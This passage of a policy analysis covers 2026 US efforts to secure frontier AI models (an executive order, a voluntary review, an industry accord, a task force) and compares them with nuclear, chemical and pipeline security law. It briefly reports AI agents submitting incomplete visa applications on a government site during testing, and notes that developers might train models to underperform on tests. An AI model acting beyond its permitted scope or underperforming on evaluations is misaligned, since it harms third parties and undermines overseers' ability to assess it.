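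A President can tell the NSA to write a test, but he needs legal authority to make a private company take it, as the steel seizure case showed. Just Security predicts, probably correctly, that courts would have quickly blocked a permit system with no plausible statute behind it. Trump could have cited the Defense Production Act or export law, but neither clearly authorises a general licensing requirement for releasing models.

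The disclaimer covers only what Section 3 authorises, and another section preserves whatever authority agencies already have. The Commerce Department therefore did not violate the order when it restricted Anthropic's models under export law ten days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from a liberal think tank, calls the two actions a "stark contradiction". They do contradict each other as policy, though not in law.

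### The framework that officials kept private

The administration finished the framework in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* says an official confirmed this to reporters without describing the contents. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials briefed a handful of companies and told them the administration would not publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders do not know, among other things, which models it covers, according to Conner's (2026) Center for American Progress article, *The Many Open Questions*.

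What the public knows comes from leaks. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report based on three sources:

- The framework covers advanced closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It exempts open-source models.
- The developer hosts the model in a secure environment during the review.
- For those 30 days, the company limits its own employees' use of the model.

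The last two terms resemble a cleared contractor's duty to control access, and are the only reported terms about how a developer must protect a model. But the account is second-hand, with no details on how secure the hosting must be or which employees lose access, and no mention of background checks or government inspection of the company. The limits reportedly last 30 days, but model weights remain worth stealing for much longer.

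Secrecy makes the framework harder for small companies to follow. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. Officials have a good reason to hide the tests, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason does not apply to the rest of the framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

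Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is suing to enforce its request for records about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports the allegation that secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption, though secrecy is not evidence of either. The suit could make agencies release the text or justify withholding it, but it would not decide whether the review is lawful. Agencies would have an easier time arguing that the text is classified than that a company's weights are, because the government wrote the framework.

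### Whether a developer can refuse

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is critics' best evidence that the review is compulsory. On June 26, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans and that "at their request" it would begin with a small group of partners, whom it had identified to officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

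Critics with very different politics concluded that the review is not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank that favours technological progress, described the order as an involuntary preapproval system and cited GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "de facto licensing regime". On this view, a developer that refuses review risks receiving an export order and losing influence over who becomes a trusted partner, and so over which customers get a new model first.

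The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes the framework as expressly voluntary and not a licensing regime. A developer that ignores the order breaks no law and faces no penalty under it. If Commerce retaliated with an export order, the developer could challenge it in court and would have strong arguments against a ban on use by ordinary customers.

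Both sides have a point. A legal right to refuse is less useful when refusing could leave a developer without a product for several weeks. But the GPT-5.6 request came before the framework existed, so it is better evidence of what officials can obtain by asking than of how the framework operates. OpenAI also did not publicly say that anyone had threatened it.

Just Security offers another explanation for the industry's cooperation. Large companies gain from a system in which they help write the rules and choose who gets early access, while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. If so, officials have little need to threaten the large companies, and those best placed to challenge the system in court have the least reason to do so.

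### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main commitments. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

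The controls mostly concern what models do. Companies must monitor models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking into other systems. A company could arguably meet all these commitments while storing its weights on a badly guarded server. The published commitments do not cover insider threats, foreign ownership or staff vetting.

Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can sue to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories wrote that it might later make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord may still have indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers and has brought cases over broken promises about data security. A company that advertised its outside audits but never hired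 an auditor might face a similar case.

Officials and the signatories set dates at a meeting on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by January 31.

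### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with the FTC's chairman, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) describes the force's main task as a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role in overseeing AI. The force must also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommend better responses, including under agencies' existing powers.

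The force adopted its charter on October 15, so the 120 days would end in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early of breaches and other failures. A company would presumably use it to report a spy's theft of model weights, so reporting through the system could come close to a cleared contractor's duty to report incidents.

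The force's leaders have already warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". Their early test case was a report that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected patch their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited the incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

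Congress has not passed a law that gives the force any power over developers. The force can recommend and coordinate, but a company that ignored its warnings would not be fined. A permanent duty to report would probably need a new statute. However, the force's members control or influence agencies that do have legal and purchasing powers, including the FTC, which brings consumer protection cases, and the Pentagon, which buys technology. A developer would therefore be unwise to treat their requests like those of an ordinary advisory committee.

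Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, wants more than self-reporting. He suggested that outside security auditors report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, which mostly apply after harm occurs and would not give inspectors access to server rooms.

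The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the group will coordinate investigations, act against foreign states that misuse AI, and develop guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures. The task force enforces existing laws. Prosecutors could use those laws to charge someone who steals a model, but they gain no new power to require the developer to improve its security.

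### When a request becomes unlawful pressure

Officials may ask a company for almost anything, and may argue and criticise as they ask. The Supreme Court explained when persuasion becomes coercion in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. According to the association's complaint, she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also publicly urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the association.

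All nine justices held that these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The test is whether an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's words and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether she mentioned consequences. As their regulator, Vullo had power over the insurers, and she allegedly offered them leniency if they dropped the association.

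The request to OpenAI has some of these features. Commerce had just used its power against a competitor, and a senior Commerce official later reminded Congress that the department had tools to limit a model's distribution. But nobody has published evidence that officials mentioned consequences to OpenAI. Altman's "bad news" comment shows that he disliked the request but doesn't establish that he felt threatened.

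A developer would find it harder to meet the requirement that the threat target speech. Officials would answer that they delayed GPT-5.6 because of what it could do to computer networks, not because of any views it might express, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. The developer would have a much better claim if officials privately demanded that its model avoid criticising the President, or threatened the company because its chief executive had criticised him. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic over the Pentagon's designation rested partly on retaliation of that kind.

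*Vullo* offers even less help against security demands. If an official threatened an export order unless a company fingerprinted its engineers, the threat would not be aimed at anyone's speech. The company would have to argue that the official was using export powers for a purpose Congress never approved. Courts usually review only an agency's final decisions, and a threat made by telephone may not count as one, so the company might have to refuse and wait for the order before it could sue.

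Customers and rivals would also have to establish standing to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a suit over federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused their injuries or would do so again. *Constitutional Collision*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB, predicts that the same rule will hinder people who claim that the government has censored an AI model. A researcher shut out of GPT-5.6 in June could have proved causation more easily than the *Murthy* plaintiffs, since OpenAI publicly attributed the limit to the government, but she would have struggled to show a continuing injury once the model was broadly released.

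A successful lawsuit may not bring damages either. In 2025, after *Vullo* returned to the appeals court, the judges held that the regulator was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### The example developer without an agreement

The example developer did not sign the accord and can decline the review. The NSA might test its model anyway, since anyone can buy access, and the order does not require the company's consent for the covered label. The label would not by itself require the company to do anything. The company's staff have no clearances, so officials could tell them the result but ordinarily could not show them the classified tests.

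If the company joined on the leaked terms, it would have to keep its next model in a secure environment and restrict its staff for up to 30 days. That could be awkward because its engineers normally keep fixing a model until the day of release. The company would also have to find out whether its thousand non-citizen staff could work on the model during the review, since the leaked terms don't cover this. After the review, it could return to its old security arrangements without breaking any published rule.

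## Nuclear plants and fuel facilities: security as a condition of a licence

An AI developer can turn down a government contract or skip a voluntary review and keep its business, but the owner of a nuclear power station must follow the government's security rules to stay open, even if it has never sold anything to the government. The U.S. Code's *License required* makes it unlawful, apart from some military work, for anyone in the United States to make, own, use, import or export a reactor without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, issues the licences and attaches security duties to them.

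These duties do not cover AI models. If the example developer bought a small reactor to power its data centre, they would require it to guard the reactor but not the model weights stored in the next building. Nuclear law is relevant because it shows how Congress can impose almost all the cleared-contractor requirements on private companies that hold no classified contract.

### The attacker a plant must be able to stop

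The NRC describes an attacker, called the design basis threat, that plants must be able to defend against, whereas many security rules ask for "adequate" protection without saying what that means. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* gives the public version, which leaves out the number of attackers. The attackers are well trained and "willing to kill or be killed", and they know which equipment to target. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, and may come by land or water, in one group or several. An insider may disable the alarms for them. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs and cyber attacks.

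Power reactors must defend against sabotage. Fuel plants that hold the most sensitive material must also defend against theft, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice (2005). Plants do not have to eliminate every risk. In 2016 the commissioners decided that the "high assurance" their security rules require is equivalent to the "reasonable assurance" in their safety rules.

The NRC's description of the threat makes security testable, because an engineer can work out whether a barrier would stop the specified vehicle bomb. Congress could do the same for AI by describing the thief a developer must be able to stop, such as a team of skilled hackers helped by a bribed engineer.

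### Guards, computers and staff

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to rewrite much of its security code. Its notice, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), also describes the existing rules. Section 73.55 requires at least ten armed responders at a power reactor, along with physical barriers, outdoor lighting and searches of people and vehicles. The guard force must hold four response drills a year, and every guard must take part in a full mock attack each year.

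Section 73.54 requires a plant to protect the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency response, but not, for example, its billing computers. An AI developer would find it harder to draw that line, since the same servers hold its model weights and handle customers' requests. No company has ever filed a report under a separate rule on reporting cyber attacks, because plants report such events under older safety and security rules.

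Section 73.56 covers the people who may enter a plant's protected area without an escort. The company verifies each person's identity, checks their credit and criminal history, and arranges a psychological assessment. Section 73.57 also requires fingerprints, which the FBI checks against its records. After a person is hired, supervisors and colleagues must watch for worrying behaviour and should report, for example, a welder who starts asking about alarm codes. Other rules require random drug and alcohol tests and limit working hours.

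This vetting differs from a security clearance in two ways that would matter to an AI company. The plant owner decides whom to admit, applying the NRC's standards, whereas a government agency decides who gets a clearance. Foreign nationals can qualify, and the NRC's guidance explains how to verify their immigration status.

Most of this work involves no classified information. A company that handles some, such as the operator of a fuel plant that uses a secret enrichment process, needs a facility clearance under Part 95 of the NRC's regulations, and its staff need personal clearances under Part 25. These companies are the "licensees" in Executive Order 12829, and they follow the NISP rule as well as the NRC's own. The NRC has proposed deleting the parts of its rule that duplicate the NISP rule. Under the proposal, a company would have to report any suspected loss of classified information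 within an hour of discovering it.

### Safeguards Information

A plant's security plan would help an attacker, but officials would have trouble classifying it under Obama's order because the company writes it. The Atomic Energy Act also lets the NRC restrict information only where a law grants that power. In June 1980, fifteen months after the *Progressive* injunction, Congress addressed this by creating a category called Safeguards Information. It covers a licensee's or applicant's detailed measures for protecting nuclear material, and the location of certain equipment vital to a plant's safety.

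Safeguards Information is the closest existing model for a law on protected weights, because it is unclassified and usually belongs to a private company. The duty to protect it also applies to anyone who holds it. A reporter who received a plan of a plant's alarm system from a guard would have to protect it even though she has no licence.

Under section 73.22 of the regulations, a person may see the information only if they need it for a particular task, pass an FBI criminal-history check, and are trustworthy and reliable. The section has no citizenship requirement. The U.S. Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $100,000 per violation, a figure the NRC raises with inflation. Each further day a violation continues counts as a new violation. Wilful violations are also crimes.

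Congress also limited the NRC's power to restrict information. The agency may do so only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to significantly harm public safety or national security by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely. It must apply "the minimum restrictions needed" and justify each new rule to Congress. It cannot use the law to hide the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments. A federal court can review an NRC decision to withhold a document from someone who requests it.

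A law on model weights could copy these limits. It might cover only weights whose theft would make a serious cyber attack significantly more likely, and it could bind a thief's customers as well as the developer.

Few nuclear plant employees need to see Safeguards Information, which describes the plant's defences, whereas model weights are an AI developer's main product and its engineers use them every day. The NRC currently requires companies to keep Safeguards Information on computers with no network connection, and admits that this significantly burdens firms designing new reactors. It proposes to let staff view the files over a network if the system meets the same federal cybersecurity standard that defence suppliers follow. A developer that serves millions of customers could not keep its weights on isolated machines.

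### Tighter rules after September 2001

On April 29, 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered existing licensees to meet a revised design basis threat. It proposed a general rule on the subject in November 2005 and published the final version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat*, in 2007. By then, plants had been following the new requirements for about four years.

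The NRC also sent orders to fuel plants. In 2002 and 2003 it wrote letters recording extra security measures for research reactors. Those letters resemble the one in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises in June 2026. The NRC had a firmer legal position than Commerce, because its statute plainly covers reactors and lets it change the terms of a licence. A company that objects to an NRC order can request a hearing.

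A broader security rule followed in March 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), it required reactors to have procedures for responding to aircraft threats, which the design basis threat does not mention.

### Mock attacks and inspections

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests plant security with "force-on-force" exercises, in which a team with simulated weapons tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the plant's guards try to stop it. Before September 2001, each site faced an NRC exercise about once every eight years, according to an NRC fact sheet. Congress shortened the interval in 2005, and the U.S. Code's *Security evaluations* now requires an evaluation with a mock attack at least once every three years. Congress also told the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that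 could affect the results.

The NRC is reducing its role in commando-style security exercises at nuclear plants. Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report, says the agency will run the exercises until 2028, after which plants will run their own under its oversight. Edward Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, compared the new exercises to a professional wrestling match. The agency replied that conflicts of interest will matter much less once the exercises become training instead of a test that plants pass or fail.

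Lyman has the better argument, since a company that stages its own test has a reason to make it easy, and a training exercise is weaker evidence that the defences work. However, the agency will still review and approve the scenarios, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission fact sheet (2026). In February 2026 its staff also recommended cutting the hours inspectors spend directly on security by about half (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026).

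### Who pays, and the 2026 proposal

Plant owners pay for the guards, vetting and drills, and their fees also cover most of the NRC's budget. The NRC estimates that the changes to security and drug-testing rules it proposed in June 2026 would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how future savings are valued. It estimates its own savings at less than $7 million.

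The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders, cut the yearly drills from four to two, and let some plants rely on police to respond to an attack. Plants would still have to be able to detect and stop the design basis threat. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) that the old rules "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists replies in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim is to save owners money.

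The NRC took public comments on the proposal until July 27, 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency has separately finalised a rule on reusing military and Energy Department test data, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under President Trump's 2025 order to overhaul them. An AI security agency with similar powers could also tighten or relax its rules without returning to Congress, so the strength of a licensing system would depend partly on who ran the agency.

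### How far the comparison with AI holds

A reactor stays in one place, while a developer may run its model in data centres that belong to other companies. An inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and armed guards would not stop a hacker. But guards are only part of nuclear security. Safeguards Information is just as easy to copy as model weights, and Congress protects it by controlling who may see it. This is a good reason to borrow the nuclear rules on vetting and access, though not the ones on armed response.

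Nuclear rules are also written for a different threat. Under FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, an applicant for a reactor licence does not have to design the plant to withstand attacks by a foreign government. The NRC's 2026 proposal describes the design basis threat as focused on non-state attackers. For AI, officials most fear theft by a foreign intelligence service, so a law that copied the nuclear rules would leave out the main threat. Congress could add foreign spies to the design basis threat, but a private company would then struggle to meet the standard with its own money. It would probably need the government to share intelligence and investigate its staff, as it does for cleared contractors.

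Measuring the hazard is a harder problem for defenders. The NRC measures the danger from a reactor in radiation doses, and its proposal would exempt a plant from most physical security rules if no attack within the design basis threat could push the dose past a set limit. There is no agreed unit for harm from AI, which is partly why the dispute over Fable 5 was so hard to settle.

Defenders of security duties for AI developers can reply that Congress did not wait for precise measurements in the nuclear case either. It let private companies own reactors under licence in 1954, and the NRC adopted the design basis threat only in 1979. But by 1954 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do, so Congress did not have to settle whether the technology was dangerous. Uncertainty about AI is a better argument against banning a model than against guarding it, because a company that guards a harmless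 model wastes some money but can still sell access to it.

The legal difference matters most for a President who wants to act alone. Before 1954 the government owned the country's reactors, so a licence gave companies a new right. AI developers already build and sell models without permission, so a licence would restrict an existing business. No statute forbids owning a powerful model without a licence, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims creating a licensing system.

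Congress could impose the same duties without requiring a licence. The NRC can already fine people who hold no licence for violating its rules on Safeguards Information. But an agency without licensing power could not threaten to withdraw permission to operate, which is the strongest sanction against a company that can easily afford fines. The agency would also need explicit authority to issue urgent orders like those of 2003.

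### The example developer under nuclear-style rules

If Congress applied the nuclear rules to frontier models, and 300 of the example developer's 3,000 employees could open the weights, those 300 would have to give fingerprints, take a psychological assessment and work alongside colleagues trained to notice warning signs. Non-citizens in this group who passed could keep their jobs. The other 2,700 employees would need an escort to enter the server rooms, though most would never have a reason to go there.

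Nuclear plants must report an actual or expected attack to the NRC within 15 minutes. Under similar rules, the developer would need someone on duty at all hours to report attacks that quickly. Every three years, hackers working for the government would try to steal a copy of the weights. The Atomic Energy Act also restricts reactor licences for companies under foreign control, so the developer might have to show that its foreign shareholders could not direct it.

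The rules would then cover all six cleared-contractor duties, and the company would pay to meet them. A cleared contractor can avoid these duties by turning down government work, but the company could avoid them only by giving up its frontier model.

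## Chemical plants and pipelines: duties scaled to risk

The government attaches security duties to the licence a nuclear company needs to operate. Owners of chemical plants and pipelines needed no such licence and were already in business when the government imposed security duties on them, so their position is closer to that of an AI developer. The chemical duties came from a statute that Congress let expire in 2023. The pipeline duties come from emergency orders that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has issued since 2021.

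### Which chemical sites had to report

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for high-risk chemical sites, and the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards took effect the next year. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit agency, explains that the regulations listed more than 300 chemicals and set a threshold quantity and concentration for them. Some could kill people nearby if they escaped, some would help a thief make a weapon, and some would become dangerous if a saboteur tampered with them. A company that held a listed chemical above its threshold, or planned to, had to report to the department.

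Quartz notes that the rules covered any site with enough of a listed chemical, including sites in agriculture, plastics and pharmaceuticals. A fertiliser dealer could work out whether it had to report by reading the list and weighing its stock, and nobody had to decide whether it counted as a chemical company. Congress left out public water systems and certain sites that already had security rules, such as port facilities.

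This kind of trigger depends on companies being honest and well informed. In 2014 GAO found that more than 1,300 facilities had reported holding ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, but state records listed more sites. Anderson (2019), testifying for GAO, said some of the additional sites did not have to report and others may have failed to. The department then compared its records with those of other agencies and the states.

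Officials decided which of the reporting sites would have security duties by scoring each one on the threat it faced, its vulnerability and the likely consequences of an attack. They placed the high-risk sites in four tiers, with the riskiest in Tier 1, and dropped the rest from the program. By February 2018 they had assessed 29,195 facilities with a revised version of the scoring method, according to GAO. In 2023 about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7%, were in a tier.

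### The 18 standards and the watch-list checks

High-risk sites had to meet 18 performance standards on matters such as the perimeter, access, computer security and staff checks. The standards described results, so a plant that had to be able to detect and delay an intruder could use guards and fences or move a tank indoors behind alarmed doors. Sites in higher risk tiers had to achieve more. Each company wrote its own site security plan, and Congress barred the department from rejecting a plan merely because it included or lacked a particular measure.

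Inspectors were supposed to check each site every two years, and before the programme lapsed they carried out about 160 inspections a month. They found problems such as missing background checks and alarms that nobody monitored. The department could order a company to correct them.

Judging thousands of different plans took much longer than checking sites against a fixed list would have. Representative Charles Dent complained in The Washington Times (2012) that by the end of 2011 officials had not approved any of the more than 4,000 plans companies had submitted. An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read, but it would need reviewers who understood how to attack a data centre.

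One standard required background checks on employees and on visitors who could enter restricted areas without an escort. A company can check a person's identity, criminal record and right to work, but only the government can search the terrorist watch list. From December 2015 the riskiest sites also had to have their people checked against that list, and in July 2019 officials extended the requirement to every high-risk site. Companies could choose among four methods:

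- Send names and dates of birth to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that ran the programme.
- Rely on another of the department's vetting schemes, such as the one for drivers who carry hazardous materials.
- Check a transport worker's credential electronically.
- Look at a badge from a federal programme that regularly vets its members. CISA considered this less secure, because a guard may not notice that a badge is fake or has expired.

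CISA vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watch list. The 13 matches are hard to interpret, since a match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and nobody knows how many people the checks deterred. But CISA spent only about $500,000 a year on the programme, or roughly a dollar per person, so it did not need to catch many people to be worthwhile, although companies also had costs.

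### Why the chemical programme lapsed

Johnson, in *Overcoming a stalemate*, notes that Congress first authorised the programme for three years, and then renewed it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that a motion to take up the bill in the Senate was blocked on July 26, shortly before senators left for recess. The authority expired on July 28.

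Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky made the objection. He argued that companies have their own incentive to protect hazardous chemicals, and told Axios that he would let the bill pass if it included his proposal to prevent duplicate federal programmes (*Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program*, 2023). ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) quotes a 2023 speech in which he said that companies had to insure their plants before the government got involved.

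Paul's argument is reasonable for theft and damage that cost the owner money. It is weaker for harm to the neighbours, because a company may not have enough money or insurance to pay for a disaster that destroys a town. Insurers also cannot search the terrorist watch list. Both points apply to model weights. A developer has a strong incentive to stop a rival from copying them, but if a thief used them to attack hospitals, most of the losses would fall on other people.

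CISA could no longer make companies report chemicals, accept inspections or follow the security plans it had approved. After four months, it estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals and that about 36,000 people had not been vetted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. 3E reports that after six months CISA had missed more than 900 inspections.

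How much security declined is unclear. HSToday reported that the programme had improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60% on average, but the figure circulated while officials were pressing Congress to renew the programme. GAO could not check the old inspection data because CISA no longer keeps them in a reliable form. CISA has not assessed the effects of the lapse.

Better evidence comes from companies that had to follow the rules and wanted part of the programme back. GAO interviewed six companies and three trade associations, and all said that losing the watch-list checks was their most significant security challenge. These companies had worked closely with CISA and may not represent the whole industry.

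Restoring the programme has also become harder. CISA's active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. According to a budget summary quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2026), the budget would also end ChemLock, CISA's voluntary advice service, but the department told GAO in August 2026 that the service continues. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary watch-list checks, but the department refused, citing legal, privacy and cost problems. Congress still had not revived the programme three years after it lapsed, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

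### The emergency power behind the pipeline directives

In May 2021 a criminal group attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline serving the East Coast for about a week. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), TSA had until then issued only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines and did not track who followed them.

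TSA relied on 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2). If TSA's administrator decides that a rule or security directive must be issued immediately to protect the transport system, the administrator must issue it without public notice and comment or approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security. The directive lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board, whose members come from seven departments and agencies, ratifies it. If ratified, it can last up to a year, and TSA may then issue a new one.

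The first two directives, in May and July 2021, applied to pipeline operators that TSA considered critical. They had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, assess their weaknesses and carry out specific technical measures. Operators objected that these measures suited office computers better than the equipment that runs pumps and valves. Restarting a control computer to install a software update, for example, may require stopping the flow of fuel.

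In July 2022 TSA rewrote the technical directive to specify outcomes. Operators had to keep an intruder in the office network from reaching the control systems, limit who could log in, watch for attacks and fix serious software flaws in order of risk. Each company proposed its own measures in a plan that TSA had to approve. The duty remains in force for companies that TSA designates as critical, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026).

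TSA also began to replace the directives with a permanent rule. Its November 2024 proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, would cover about 293 companies, of which 115 operate pipelines and the rest run railways, public transport or long-distance buses. Pipeline and rail companies would compare their defences with a target each year, adopt an approved plan, have independent assessors test it and report incidents within 24 hours. Bus companies would mainly have to report incidents. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years.

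The comment period ended in February 2025, but TSA had not finished the rule by June 2026. The Congressional Research Service suggests that President Trump's orders to reduce regulation could delay or narrow it. Without a final rule, the emergency directives have served as the industry's long-term rules, which is the main complaint against them.

### What courts have said about the directives

Two freight railways owned by the Canadian company CN sued TSA over similar directives for railways. Trade associations supported them, arguing that TSA had used emergency power to regulate for years without showing an emergency, which denied companies the chance to comment in a public rulemaking (Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*).

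The Seventh Circuit rejected the challenge in August 2025 in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*. CN had argued that an emergency is a sudden event, like a fire or flood. The judges found this intuitive but relied on the statute, which requires only that TSA's head determine that immediate action is necessary. They noted that six national emergencies had lasted more than 25 years, and that TSA had updated each directive using recent intelligence on Russian and Chinese hackers. They also held that TSA did not have to weigh costs against benefits, because Congress imposed that duty for a "regulation" and did not mention directives.

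The court added that directives are probably not the right way to create permanent, elaborate compliance programmes, and it relied on TSA's stated plan to make a proper rule. That reasoning weakens each year the rule remains unfinished. A later challenger could also cite the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff decision, in which Chief Justice Roberts warned about emergency powers. But the statute in that case did not mention tariffs, whereas Congress expressly gave TSA the power to issue security directives.

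In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld emergency cybersecurity requirements that TSA had imposed on airports and airlines in 2023. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that Congress had given TSA "substantial authority", according to Bloomberg Law's *TSA Defeats Spokane Airport Board’s Cybersecurity Rule Challenge* (2026). The ruling was not about pipelines, but TSA issued its pipeline directives under the same power.

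TSA lost *City of Billings v. TSA*, decided the day after the railway case, because it skipped public comment without a valid exemption. It had amended security programmes to require airports to screen their workers. The D.C. Circuit held that this requirement had the force of law, according to AAAE's *Court Issues Ruling on Aviation Worker Screening Litigation* (2025). *Behind Closed Doors No More*, an analysis by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, explains that TSA could not forgo comment just because it assumed there was little need to hear from the public. If officials ever enforced the unpublished framework for reviewing AI models as though it were mandatory, a developer could cite this case, but it would first have to prove that the supposedly voluntary framework binds it.

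These rulings don't give the government power over the example developer. Congress made TSA responsible for security in all modes of transport, which doesn't cover a company that trains AI models, and no agency has similar responsibility for AI security. If a pipeline operator used the company's model to control its pumps, TSA could impose conditions on the operator, and the operator might then require the developer to meet them by contract.

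### Lessons for an AI security law

Congress could follow the chemical list's approach and choose a trigger that developers can calculate for themselves. The computing threshold in the 2023 reporting order worked this way, but the classified test under Executive Order 14409 does not. The ammonium nitrate case suggests that officials should also check developers' reports against other records, such as large purchases of chips or data centre capacity.

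Tiers would keep that broad trigger from burdening every developer equally. A developer whose model is no more capable than those anyone can download might only have to file a report, while one whose model can break into well-defended networks would need an approved security plan and regular inspections. Some AI bills would use hazard levels in a similar way.

Both programmes also show why a law should state required outcomes rather than list technical measures. TSA had to rewrite its technical list within a year, and a list for AI developers would go out of date at least as fast. But outcomes are harder to enforce, because an inspector can see at once that a fence is missing, while judging whether a company would detect a skilled intruder takes expertise and usually a test. Given the chemical programme's backlog, Congress would need to fund enough experts before the duty began.

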